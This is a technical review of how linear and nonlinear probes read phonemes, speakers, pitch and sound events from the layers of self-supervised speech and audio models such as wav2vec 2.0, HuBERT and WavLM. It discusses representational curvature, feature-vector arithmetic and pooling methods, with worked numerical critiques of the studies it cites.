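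In wav2vec 2.0, decoders trained on one layer could recover the spoken content from other layers across layers 1 to 10, with a sharp break at layer 11. In WavLM, the layers formed two groups, 1 to 6 and 6 to 12, which roughly match the high-curvature and low-curvature layers. Swapping decoders between layers preserved the words better than the speaker's voice. Decoders trained on deep layers also worked better on early layers than the reverse, which Sadok and Alameda-Pineda interpret as deep layers discarding acoustic detail.

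A failed swap shows that two layers use different formats, but not that either has lost information. Suppose one layer only rotates the vectors of the layer before it. Curvature and entropy stay the same, and a newly trained linear probe scores just as well, but the old decoder fails because each direction now encodes different information. The decoder test can therefore detect changes in format that probes miss, since researchers train a new probe on each layer.

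### Does flattening make phonemes separable?

The linear probes predicted the phoneme, the pitch and the speaker. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda then correlated the probes' performance with the geometry of the layers.

| Probe's target | Correlation with entropy | Correlation with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Speaker | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Phoneme | −0.46 | −0.57 |

Smoother layers were worse for pitch and speakers but somewhat better for phonemes, so they are not easier to probe in general. For phonemes, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda propose that the network flattens its deep layers "to facilitate linear separability".

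Curvature alone can't determine separability, because a probe that reads one frame at a time ignores the order of the frames. If we shuffle the frames of a recording together with their labels, the probe gets the same training data and the same score. But the frames are now in random order, so we would expect an average curvature of 2.09, whatever it was before.

Flattening can make a probe's task harder. Suppose successive frames lie at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 1), and the phoneme depends on whether the second coordinate is 0 or 1. The path turns by 90° at each interior point. If a layer shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth, the turns fall to about 11°. The phonemes are still linearly separable, but the margin is ten times narrower. Conversely, a layer could pack each phoneme into a tight cluster, with the frames scattered at random around its centre. A linear probe would then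 be nearly perfect, but the path within each cluster would be jagged, with a curvature close to 2.09 radians (120°).

The measurements also count against a simple link between flatness and separability:

- Mel spectrograms have lower curvature than most of the layers, although they are the raw material that the networks are supposed to untangle. The comparison is a little uneven, because spectrograms often have more frames per second than these models, which lowers the angles.
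- Before training, HuBERT's curvature was about 1.16 in every layer, slightly lower than in the deep layers of the trained models. During training it rose to about 1.42 and then fell again in the deeper layers. If flatness were enough, the untrained network would be at least as good for phonemes as the trained one.
- In data2vec, phoneme accuracy peaked at layer 4, but curvature kept falling all the way to the top.
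- Fine-tuning data2vec on transcribed speech raised curvature from layer 9 upwards, and more transcribed speech raised it further. Such training usually puts a linear classifier on top of the network, so we would expect it to make speech sounds easier to separate there, not harder.

Depth could explain much of the correlation between pitch accuracy and curvature, since both tend to fall from the early layers to the late ones. If each had a correlation of −0.9 with depth and they were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would be 0.81, almost the same as the reported 0.82.

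Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, show how much such a control can change the result. They used linear regression to predict people's brain activity while reading from the activations of Pythia language models at 19 stages of training. This amounts to a linear probe with brain activity as its target. In the model with 160 million parameters, lower curvature went with better predictions, and the median correlation between curvature and prediction accuracy across brain regions was −0.84. When they allowed each layer its own baseline and controlled for training time, the median effect changed sign, to +0.13, and was not significant in any region. With these controls, the largest model, with a billion parameters, was the only one in which lower curvature went with better predictions in all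 six regions, and the effect was significant in four.

The link between phonemes and low curvature could also have a common cause. Suppose each layer replaces every frame with the average of itself and the next frame. If the frames within a phoneme scatter independently around its centre, this averaging smooths the path and reduces the scatter. The table shows a stretch of frames from a single phoneme.

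| Rounds of averaging | Curvature | Scatter left (variance) | Frames mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.09 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 38% | 3 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 31% | 4 |

The probe benefits from the reduced scatter, and the lower curvature is a side effect. The benefit runs out because four frames already cover about 80 milliseconds, which is longer than many phonemes. Further averaging mostly mixes neighbouring sounds, while the path keeps getting straighter. This would fit data2vec, where phoneme accuracy peaks early and curvature continues to fall. Real transformer layers do much more than average neighbours, so this is only one possible explanation.

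Sadok and Alameda-Pineda leave causal links to future work. A direct test would train speech models with and without a curvature penalty, as King and colleagues did for text, and compare phoneme probes at the same depth. Until such a test is done, curvature is best treated as a description of a layer, not as the reason a probe succeeds.

### Curved surfaces and straight probes

Manifold curvature is more directly relevant to linear probes, because it concerns where the classes lie. For two vectors *h*₁ and *h*₂, the scores of a linear probe differ by *w* · (*h*₁ − *h*₂). This difference depends only on the chord, the straight line between the vectors, and not on the path along the surface. For example, London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart over the ground, but the chord through the Earth is only about 12,400 kilometres long.

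Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, derived a limit on probe scores from this. Their main subject is how well probes detect demographic attributes when only some of the texts mention them, but one of their theorems concerns classes on a sphere. A sphere with curvature *k* has a radius of 1/√*k*. If two class centres are a distance *r* apart along its surface, the chord between them is

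(2/√*k*) sin(√*k* *r*/2).

The chord is never longer than *r* or the sphere's diameter, 2/√*k*. Hai and Li scatter the points of each class around its centre. If the scatter has a standard deviation of σ along the chord and each class covers only a small part of the surface, the best AUC of a linear probe is approximately Φ(chord/(√2 σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

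Suppose σ = 0.5 and *k* = 4, so the sphere has a radius of 0.5. If the classes are 0.75 apart along the surface, the chord is 0.68 and the AUC is 0.83. If they are 1.5 apart, the chord is only 1.00 and the AUC is 0.92. On a flat surface, the same two distances would give AUCs of 0.86 and 0.98. At 1.5, the classes are almost on opposite sides of the sphere, so moving them further apart would hardly improve the AUC.

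The limit matters only if the scatter is large compared with the sphere. With σ = 0.1, the chord of 1.00 gives an AUC of practically 1. In the six language models that Hai and Li tested, linear probes perfectly separated sentences that differed only in a demographic term, so curvature did not limit the probes.

### Would a nonlinear probe do better?

Hai and Li used simulated points on spheres to test whether a probe that can follow the surface, rather than the chord, does better than a linear probe. They tried two nonlinear probes, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and an MLP with one hidden layer. In every case where curvature should have lowered the linear probe's AUC by more than 0.02, both nonlinear probes scored the same as the linear probe or worse.

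They also built an ideal competitor to the linear probe, using the exact sphere. It moved each point back onto the sphere and measured distances along the surface. With *k* = 4 and *r* = 1.5, its AUC was 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe.

Hai and Li write in their abstract that these experiments confirm that the ceiling "is specific to linear readout". But they report in their results section and conclusion that under this kind of noise the ceiling applies to every probe they tried. The detailed results support the second claim.

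The outcome follows almost directly from how the data was generated. Most of the scatter was equal in all directions, including away from the surface. For such scatter, the best possible classifier assigns each point to the nearer of the two centres. Its boundary is a flat plane halfway along the chord between them, which a linear probe can already draw.

If the scatter stayed on the surface, Hai and Li's own formula implies that a linear probe would lose nothing, so there would be no loss for a nonlinear probe to recover, as they suggest it could. When two points are near opposite ends of a sphere, moving along the surface from either one is almost at right angles to the chord between them, so it barely changes the linear probe's score. The chord is shorter than the path along the surface, but the scatter along the chord shrinks by a larger factor. If the scatter along the surface has a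 standard deviation of τ, the linear probe's separation is (2/√*k*) tan(√*k* *r*/2)/τ, which is never less than the *r*/τ of a flat surface.

So for two compact classes on a sphere, the ceiling comes from how far apart the classes can be, not from a weakness of linear probes. A nonlinear probe has an advantage only when the classes are arranged differently, as in the exclusive-or problem.

### When bending helps and when it hurts

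Bending a representation can let a linear probe separate classes that it couldn't separate before. In the exclusive-or example, the ReLU did this by bending a line that had one class in the middle. Similarly, a flat boundary can separate medium pitch from low and high pitch if the three lie along an arc, but not if they lie along a straight line.

Bending can hurt a linear probe more when the target is a number. Suppose a layer places pitch evenly along a half circle, from lowest to highest. The best linear regressor then reaches an R-squared of 0.985. If the same pitch range covers a full circle, the best R-squared falls to 0.61, because the lowest and highest pitches lie next to each other. Position still determines pitch exactly except where the ends meet, so an MLP probe could learn to read it. A gap between the linear and MLP probes is therefore a useful sign of bending when the target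 is a number.

### Covering a curve with many linear probes

Researchers can also keep the probes linear and use several of them, each suited to one part of the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) did this in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. The team gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched that distribution. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, kept the standard deviation at 100, and found that the activations for the nine means lay along a smooth but clearly curved path.

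They then trained a nine-way linear probe on each layer, with one weight vector per mean. Its accuracy on held-out data was 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing. The curve therefore did not prevent linear separation. Separate probes that each distinguished one mean from all the others worked less well, probably because a single flat boundary must then separate a value from its neighbours on both sides.

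The nine weight vectors changed gradually from one mean to the next, and Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the vector for a mean in between by interpolating. They call such a family of vectors a linear field probe, a term that Yocum and colleagues introduced in 2025. The probe has a separate direction for each value of the mean rather than a single direction for all of them, and together these directions cover the curve. Its formula is *f*(*x*, μ) = *x* · Ψ(μ), where Ψ(μ) is the weight vector for the value μ.

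A probe trained on one part of a curved representation may not work on the rest. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 also worked on neighbouring pairs, such as 350 and 400, but its accuracy dropped for pairs further away. Similarly, if a layer in a speech model encodes pitch along a curve, a probe trained only on low voices may fail on high ones, even though the layer encodes both equally well.

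How much a surface bends is not enough to predict a probe's score, because the score also depends on how the labels are laid out on the surface. Sarfati and colleagues give the example of a helicoid, a surface shaped like a spiral ramp. A single flat plane separates the classes if they depend only on position along one axis, however much the ramp twists, but no plane can separate them if the class changes in other ways along the ramp.

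The curve matters most when researchers try to change what the model does. Sarfati and colleagues took activations for a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards those for 700. Halfway there, the model's predictions had a mean of about 500 but were spread much too widely, because the straight line leaves the curve. When the researchers moved the activations along the curve instead, the mean shifted to 500 and the spread stayed close to 100.

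## Where in a speech model can phonemes, speakers and pitch be read?

In most self-supervised speech models, probes read pitch and the speaker's voice best in the early layers, and phonemes and words best in the middle or upper layers. Probe results in the last few layers depend on the training target.

Pasad, Chou and Livescu mapped much of this pattern in wav2vec 2.0 in 2021, and Pasad, Shi and Livescu compared more models in 2023. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a layer's activations that correlate best with weighted sums of other variables, such as word labels. According to the account in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), linguistic information in wav2vec 2.0 peaked in the middle layers and dropped sharply towards the top, but lasted into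 the final layers in versions fine-tuned to transcribe speech.

### Five properties across twelve layers

Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, probed five properties in the same two models. They trained the small versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on 960 hours of English audiobooks, saved copies during training, and fitted an MLP probe to every layer of every copy. The table gives the best score at the end of training, with the layer in brackets. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect probe scores 1.

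| Property | Measure | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch in hertz | R-squared | 0.89 (1) | 0.92 (1) |
| Pitch high or low for this speaker | F1 | 0.85 (7) | 0.86 (5) |
| Boundary between phonemes | F1 | 0.76 (4) | 0.79 (1) |
| Position of the stressed syllable | F1 | 0.865 (7) | 0.88 (8) |
| Phoneme, out of 38 | F1 | 0.76 (9) | 0.83 (8) |

The first two rows both concern pitch, but the labels differ. Pitch in hertz is a property of the sound at one moment. To label a frame as high or low for the speaker, Tanibata and colleagues compared the frame's pitch with the speaker's median, so the same pitch can be high for one person and low for another. The best layer for pitch in hertz was the first, while the best layer for the high or low label was in the middle of the network, where R-squared for pitch in hertz fell to about 0.7.

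Which layer scores best matters little when all layers score about the same. For relative pitch, all 12 layers scored between 0.80 and 0.86, and for boundaries, between 0.73 and 0.79. Scores for phonemes and absolute pitch change much more with depth, and in opposite directions. This fits the correlations with curvature that Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found, since curvature also changes with depth.

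### The training target shapes the top layers

HuBERT is trained in two stages with different targets. The first model predicts clusters of MFCC features, and the second, which starts again from random weights, predicts clusters of the first model's layer 6 features. After 250,000 updates each, phonemes were easiest to read at layer 5 in the first model and at layer 9 in the second. The architecture, data and loss function were the same, so the new targets are the likely cause of the shift.

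Tanibata and colleagues repeated the phoneme task with a linear probe to check whether the MLP's hidden layer had produced this result. The same layers scored best. In the top three layers, the linear probe's average F1 rose from 0.56 at the end of the first stage to 0.72 at the end of the second, and the MLP probe's rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The gap between the two probes also shrank, which suggests that the second set of targets made phonemes more linearly separable in those layers. They ran this check only for phonemes and trained each model only once.

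De Heer Kloots and colleagues found a similar shift in Dutch. They trained two copies each of wav2vec 2.0, first-stage HuBERT and second-stage HuBERT on 831 hours of speech, and examined nine kinds of structure, from acoustics to syntax. All the test recordings came from one speaker, so differences between voices could not affect the scores. For phones, syllables and words, they measured how well the classes formed separate clusters after a linear projection. On every kind of structure, the speech-trained models generally scored higher than a baseline wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of non-speech sound.

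In wav2vec 2.0 and first-stage HuBERT, scores for acoustic, phonetic and syllabic structure peaked one after another in the earlier layers. Scores for most word-level and syntactic structure peaked at layer 7, and scores fell towards the last layer. In second-stage HuBERT, phones, syllables and word forms stayed well separated up to the last layer, but scores for meaning and syntax peaked earlier and then declined. Its best scores were higher than the first-stage model's for every kind of linguistic structure. The improvement on syntax is surprising because the second-stage model's training targets came from layer 6 of the first-stage model, and that layer did no better on syntax than the non-speech baseline.

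The same split between sound and grammar may explain an apparent conflict with He, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose tasks concerned grammar and meaning. *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* reported that probe performance in self-supervised models, including HuBERT and WavLM, peaks in the middle layers and drops sharply in the last few. He, Wang and colleagues turned 116,300 pairs of written sentences into synthetic speech. Each pair had one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, such as "The hospital appreciates Claire" and "The hospitals appreciates Claire". For 71 tasks and 16 models, they averaged each sentence's frames and trained a linear probe to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones.

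The self-supervised models reached over 90% accuracy on syntax, 80% to 90% on word forms such as plurals, and only about 60% on meaning. At their best layers, they did better than encoders trained to recognise speech, although they were trained without text. Accuracy for the speech recognisers and the encoders of audio language models stayed level or rose up to the last layer. Their training ends in text, so linguistic information is still useful in that layer.

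The high syntax scores may overstate how much grammar these models represent. In one pair, the only difference is that the acceptable sentence has "really" where the unacceptable one has "ever". If the same word marks the unacceptable sentences throughout a task, a probe can score well by detecting that word. All the recordings also use the same synthetic English voice.

### Speakers, tempo and emotion

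Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed 11 models for speaker identity and five other attributes. They averaged the frames of each utterance and trained an MLP probe on 212,400 utterances drawn from a set of 1,327 speakers. Pitch, which they labelled as low, normal or high for the whole corpus, was easiest to read from the convolutional output or the first transformer layer in all 11 models. Tempo was easiest to read in the upper half of every model, and emotion mostly in the middle. Speaker identity was easiest to read at layer 7 or earlier in every model except the small wav2vec 2.0, where the best layer was 9.

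On 23,603 validation utterances, the best speaker accuracy was 72% to 84% in the small models and 95% to 99% in the larger ones. The probe saw each training utterance only once, in about 207 updates, so the scores reflect both how quickly a probe can learn the speakers from a layer and how separable the speakers are.

Chiu and colleagues also report that speaker accuracy recovers in the final layers of some large models, contrary to the usual view that these layers discard information about the speaker. Their test set has only 200 utterances, so at an accuracy of 80% the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, and a small recovery could be due to chance.

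For comparison, probes on five networks trained specifically to recognise speakers reached about 98% on speaker identity, but only 84% to 86% on pitch and 67% to 69% on tempo. Probes on the self-supervised models reached 92% to 93% on pitch and 82% to 88% on tempo. Training a network only to tell voices apart seems to make it lose much of the information about how a person is speaking at a given moment.

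### What does a model learn first?

Tanibata and colleagues could detect phoneme boundaries with an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68 and relative pitch with 0.74 after only 100 training updates, when phoneme identity was still at 0.18. By 50,000 updates, wav2vec 2.0 had reached 0.75 for phonemes and 0.87 for stress, the latter close to its final score. HuBERT improved more slowly on both. The stress figures are less certain because they come from 600 short clips of ten speakers.

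Tanibata and colleagues found that phoneme boundaries were among the first properties to emerge during training and phoneme identity was the last. They had expected prosody (pitch, stress and rhythm) to emerge before phonetic information, as it seems to in infants. They conclude that a property emerges later the further it is from the raw sound. But a network is almost untrained after 100 updates. Boundaries and pitch may be readable that early because the input and the architecture already make them easy to read, with little learning needed.

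In the Dutch wav2vec 2.0 models, most linguistic scores overtook the de Heer Kloots team's non-speech baseline at around 10,000 training updates. Parts of speech took about 25,000 updates, and the grammatical links between words about 50,000. Doubling the training from 100,000 to 200,000 updates consistently improved only the scores for grammatical links. The layer profiles settled between 10,000 and 50,000 updates and changed little afterwards.

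*Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón et al., 2026) found the same order with a different probe. The probe is a linear projection of a layer, chosen so that the distances between vectors match distances from linguistic theory. The theoretical distance between two vowels is the number of articulatory features on which they differ, and between two words it is the number of links separating them in the sentence's grammatical tree. In wav2vec 2.0 trained on English, the rank correlation with these theoretical distances reached 0.75 for vowels (0.2 in an untrained network) and 0.76 for syntax. Phoneme structure emerged first, after training on about a billion words, counting repetitions.

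The control models were trained on French, music or environmental sounds. They did poorly on English phonemes but surprisingly well on syntax, because neighbouring words are often linked grammatically and a probe can score well from word order alone. Only the English-trained models had distances that fitted the grammatical tree better than they fitted a simple chain of words. For word meaning, the best score was about 0.1, and the control models did about as well, so most of that score probably came from how the words sound.

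### Adding and subtracting speech sounds

Layer profiles don't show how a layer arranges speech sounds. A phone is a single speech sound, which linguists write in square brackets and describe by features such as voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds. [b] and [d] are voiced, and [p] and [t] are their unvoiced counterparts. [b] and [p] are made with the lips, and [d] and [t] with the tip of the tongue.

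If a layer represents each feature as a fixed direction, subtracting [t] from [d] should leave only voicing, and adding the result to [p] should give [b]. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, with [p] at (1, 1), [t] at (1, 3), [b] at (3, 1) and [d] at (3, 3). Then [d] − [t] is (2, 0), and [p] + (2, 0) is (3, 1), the position of [b].

In *[b] = [d] − [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models work like this. They used TIMIT, a corpus of 630 speakers reading English sentences, and VoxAngeles, a corpus of recorded words in 95 other languages. From a standard table of features, they made 236 sets of four phones for TIMIT and 468 for VoxAngeles. For each set, they calculated a vector for one phone, the target, from the other three and measured its cosine similarity to real examples of the target. The calculation counted as a success if this similarity was higher than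 that between the target and other phones, but lower than that between two examples of the target.

| Representation | Best layer on TIMIT | TIMIT (%) | VoxAngeles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, large | Last | 94 | 45 |
| WavLM, large | Last | 92 | 93 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | Middle | 61 | 39 |
| MFCC | – | 19 | 19 |
| Mel spectrogram | – | 0 | 0 |

All three networks were trained only on English, but 316 of the 468 VoxAngeles sets contain at least one phone absent from the English data. WavLM's 93% is therefore good evidence that its feature directions extend to new sounds.

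However, a calculation could pass this test even if [d] − [t] added nothing useful, because [p] is already more like [b] than most phones are. The MFCC baseline also depends heavily on how it is computed. When Choi and colleagues cut each phone out of the recording before computing its MFCCs, the baseline's success rate rose to 67% on TIMIT and 50% on VoxAngeles. That beats wav2vec 2.0 on both corpora and HuBERT on VoxAngeles, but not WavLM.

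### What happens when the voicing vector is scaled?

A single pair of phones gives a noisy direction, because the two often differ in more than one feature. Choi and colleagues therefore computed each feature's vector as a difference of means. For voicing,

*v* = (mean of all voiced consonants) − (mean of all unvoiced consonants).

A few hundred examples on each side gave almost the same vector as the whole training set. A vector computed from a single pair of phones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector from the whole set, even with hundreds of recordings of each phone.

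Projecting a phone onto *v* works as a linear probe that needs no training beyond computing two means. If the phones scatter equally in all directions around each mean, no other linear probe can do better. Otherwise, a trained probe may do better by tilting away from the directions with the most scatter.

To test how the feature vectors affect sound, Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that turns WavLM's last-layer vectors back into audio. They added λ*v* to every frame of a chosen phone, where *v* is a feature vector and λ is between −5 and 5, and measured the resulting audio. All eight features they tested changed the sound in the direction phonetics predicts. For a [b], a negative λ on the voicing vector delayed the start of voicing, and a positive λ moved it earlier. With a large positive λ, voicing started while the lips were still closed. The vector for lip rounding lowered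 the resonances of the vowel [i], although English has no rounded version of that vowel.

These changes were gradual, so the layer represents degrees of voicing and not just two categories. They were not always linear, and they levelled off for some phones that already had the feature. The experiment shows that a decoder can use these directions. It doesn't show that WavLM uses them, because the researchers changed only the last layer and no later part of WavLM could respond.

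Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, used the same kind of vectors to recognise phones. They projected each frame onto the feature vectors and picked the phone whose known features fitted best. Eighteen transcribed utterances, less than a minute of speech, worked about as well as the full three-hour training set. When they supplied the true boundaries between phones, the error on VoxAngeles was 6.4 for phones in the training data and 9.4 for other phones. Without the true boundaries, the error on TIMIT was 22.9, compared with 7.2 for a fully fine-tuned network, so most of the difficulty was in finding the boundaries.

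### Why centre frames give cleaner vectors

A phone in TIMIT lasts 83 milliseconds on average, or about four frames. The first study of phone arithmetic averaged each phone's frames. A follow-up, *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), used only the middle frame, and the arithmetic succeeded about as often or more often.

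This is probably because each frame also carries information about its neighbours. Choi and colleagues computed separate vectors for the previous, current and next phone for voicing and seven other features. The vectors for different positions were nearly at right angles. A frame can therefore indicate that the previous phone was voiced without making the current one look voiced. As a recording crosses from one phone to the next, the first phone's features fade from the "current" directions and appear in the "previous" ones. On average, this switch happened at the boundaries human annotators marked.

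Frames near a boundary are partway through this switch. Suppose the "current phone is voiced" score over four frames is 0.4, 1, 1 and 0.6. The average is 0.75, but either middle frame alone gives 1. Averaging also mixes in some of the neighbouring phone, especially if the marked boundary is off by a frame. Choi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it could be tested by averaging only the frames well away from a boundary.

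### Do speakers and phonemes occupy separate directions?

As in the earlier example of 50 words, if a change of speaker shifts every phoneme along the same directions, a linear probe can be unaffected by the speaker if its weights are at right angles to those directions. The speaker directions don't have to be at right angles to the ones that separate phonemes, but it helps if they are. Suppose two phonemes are 1 apart along (1, 0), and changing the speaker moves both along (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) is unaffected by the speaker, but the phonemes are only 0.8 apart along its direction. In general, the gap is multiplied by the sine of the angle between the speaker and phoneme directions, so nothing is lost at 90°.

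In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) found that two speech models encode speakers and phones in directions nearly at right angles to each other. When they removed the speaker directions from the vectors, probes could no longer identify the speaker, and phones became easier to tell apart than with an earlier method of removing speaker differences. Removing these directions also worked for speakers whose speech had not been used to find them.

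Near-right angles between speaker and phone directions are weak evidence that a model has learned to separate the two, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares six trained models with untrained ones. The researchers averaged the vectors for each of 39 phones and each of 40 speakers. Then they removed the main speaker directions one by one and measured how much of the variance between the phone averages remained. Much of it remained in all six trained models. In an untrained recurrent network, the two strongest speaker directions lined up closely with the two strongest phone directions, so training made a clear difference. An untrained HuBERT also scored fairly high on the variance measure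 in its last layers, though lower than the trained models.

Within each trained model, phone probes worked better in layers with more orthogonal directions, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 in the transformers. Their performance correlated more strongly, at 0.69 to 0.90, with how evenly the phone averages were spread over many directions. Speaker accuracy was not reliably related to orthogonality in any single model. These measures use only averages, so they miss interactions such as one speaker's unusual pronunciation of a particular vowel.

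Tone is harder than phones to separate from the speaker. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, 2025) tested Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, in which the pitch pattern of a syllable can change the word. Phone and speaker directions were again largely orthogonal, with little variation across layers. Tone and speaker directions were less orthogonal, which makes sense because voices also differ in pitch. They were most orthogonal when the model was trained on the same tonal language it was tested on.

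### Why studies disagree about the best layer

Some disagreements between results come from the choice of measure. Choi and colleagues' success rates for phone arithmetic peaked in the last layer of HuBERT and WavLM. When they instead compared differences between phones, such as [b] − [p] and [d] − [t], the peak was usually in an intermediate layer, and the three models looked more alike.

An offset shared by all vectors could explain part of this. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), and raises the cosine to 0.995. Something similar happens in the late layers of wav2vec 2.0, where all the similarities approach 1 and the success rate falls. Subtracting one phone's vector from another's cancels the offset, and a linear probe can correct for it with its bias term. Cosine similarity can therefore make a layer look much less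 readable than it is to a linear probe.

The best layer can also depend on which sounds are tested. In WavLM, calculations with vowels had an early peak, within the first 10 layers. Calculations with consonants had a peak between layers 10 and 20, and on TIMIT they also had an earlier peak. Choi and colleagues suggest that consonants depend more on the surrounding sounds, which deeper layers incorporate. A test with many consonants could therefore give better results at a deeper layer.

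Pooling may explain the largest conflict between studies, which is over where speakers can be read in the small wav2vec 2.0. Chiu and colleagues identified speakers best at layer 9, but Mohamed and colleagues found that the later layers did worse than an untrained network. Chiu and colleagues averaged all the frames of an utterance and used an MLP probe, while Mohamed and colleagues gave a linear probe one frame at a time.

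Suppose two speakers' average vectors are 1 apart, and changing sounds scatter the frames along the same line with a standard deviation of 5. A probe that reads one frame is wrong 46% of the time. If it reads the average of 400 independent frames, or eight seconds of speech, the standard deviation falls to 0.25 and the error to 2.3%. Real frames are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but averaging still helps whenever a property stays the same for the whole recording. For judging grammar, He and colleagues likewise found that an average over the sentence beat any single frame, whereas for phones, which change every few frames, the middle frame does at least as well as the average.

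## Why do frozen audio models often score poorly under a simple probe?

Averaging a recording's frames helps a probe identify the speaker, because the voice is present throughout, but it makes a brief sound harder to detect. Models of everyday sounds usually cut a spectrogram into small patches and compute a vector for each patch at every layer. A ten-second clip typically gives 512 patches (64 time steps by 8 frequency bands), and a dog's bark may fill only a few of them. A probe that reads the average of all the patch vectors may miss the bark, even if the encoder represents it clearly.

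Suppose each clip has 100 patches, at most one of which contains a bark, and we score each patch along the direction that best distinguishes barks. Patches without a bark average 0, and a patch with a bark averages 5. All scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often three readouts are wrong if half of the clips contain a bark.

| What the probe reads | Error |
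|---|---|
| The patch where the bark would be | 0.6% |
| The highest score among the 100 patches | 4% |
| The average of the 100 patches | 40% |

Suppose a dog bark raises a probe's score by 5 in one of 100 frames, and each frame's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over all the frames shrinks the bark's effect to 0.05 but the noise only to 0.1, so the bark is hard to detect. Taking the highest score works much better, without having to locate the bark first.

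Many encoders also have a summary token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches through attention. Probes often read this token instead of an average, but one vector must still represent several short sounds. Rauch, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Unmute the Patch Tokens*, call this the pooling bottleneck and argue that it explains why audio researchers still fine-tune whole encoders to compare them, while vision researchers often use probes.

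### Matching patches to prototypes

Rauch and colleagues tested six self-supervised encoders on 14 datasets (13 according to their abstract). Five datasets contain overlapping everyday sounds, seven contain birdsong, and two have one sound per clip. The best known is AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with labels for 527 sounds. The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP. For each sound, the probe ranks all the clips, and average precision is high if the clips that contain the sound are near the top, with 100 for a perfect ranking. mAP is the mean of these scores over all sounds.

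The protobin probe learns a set of prototypes, which are vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. For each prototype, it computes the cosine similarity with every patch and keeps the highest value. A linear classifier then predicts each sound from these values, learning which prototypes count as evidence for which sound. One prototype can match a bark in one part of the spectrogram while another matches speech elsewhere, so the two sounds don't have to share a vector. Limiting the entries to +1 and −1 saves memory, and unrestricted prototypes scored about the same.

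Protobin beat a linear probe on the summary token by an average of 14.41 points on the five datasets of everyday sounds, and by 12.16 points on birdsong. Attentive probes, which learn how much weight to give each patch but still combine the patches into one vector, scored between the two. The paper reports that they trailed protobin by 4.59 points on everyday sounds, although its detailed results show a gap of about 3.3 points for the best attentive probe.

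The choice of probe also changed which encoder looked best. The ASiT encoder ranked second of six under the linear probe and last under protobin.

Overlapping sounds can't fully explain the low scores, because the linear probe also did badly on clips with a single sound. It recognised only 12.4% of spoken commands with the encoder A-MAE, compared with 79.5% for protobin and 84.9% for an attentive probe. Attentive probes often matched or beat protobin on these single-sound clips, but protobin beat them on AudioSet with every encoder. We would expect this if a single vector is a handicap mainly when several sounds overlap.

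Training can put the missing information into a summary token. Before fine-tuning, the encoder EAT scored 17.3 on a small subset of AudioSet under the linear probe and 31.7 under protobin. After its developers fine-tuned it on AudioSet's labels, it scored 44.3 and 44.6. On birdsong, however, the linear probe still did worst.

### How much of the gap to fine-tuning can a probe close?

EAT scored 40.2 when fine-tuned on the small AudioSet subset, so Protobin closed 63% of the gap between the linear probe and fine-tuning. That was the largest share among the five encoders for which Rauch and colleagues list a fine-tuned score. Protobin closed 58%, 48% and 48% of the gap for three of the others, and only 13% for ASiT.

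Ghaffari, Rauch and colleagues (2026), in *BAT*, extended the method to use every layer. Their convex gated probe, or CGP, first scales all vectors to length 1. It then mixes the layers with learned weights α that are positive and add up to 1:

mixed vector = α₁*z*₁ + α₂*z*₂ + … + α₁₂*z*₁₂,

where *z*₁ to *z*₁₂ are a patch's vectors at the 12 layers. The probe compares the mixed patches with 10,000 prototypes and keeps the highest and lowest similarity for each. It adds the similarity between each prototype and the summary token, mixed in the same way, and passes all 30,000 numbers to a linear classifier.

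The table gives mAP on the small AudioSet subset. The numbers in brackets are the share of the gap to fine-tuning that each probe closes. BAT is the team's new encoder.

| Encoder | Linear | Linear, layers mixed | Protobin | CGP | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT | 26.2 | 30.0 (25%) | 36.0 (64%) | 37.7 (75%) | 41.6 |
| EAT | 21.6 | 28.8 (39%) | 32.9 (60%) | 35.3 (73%) | 40.4 |
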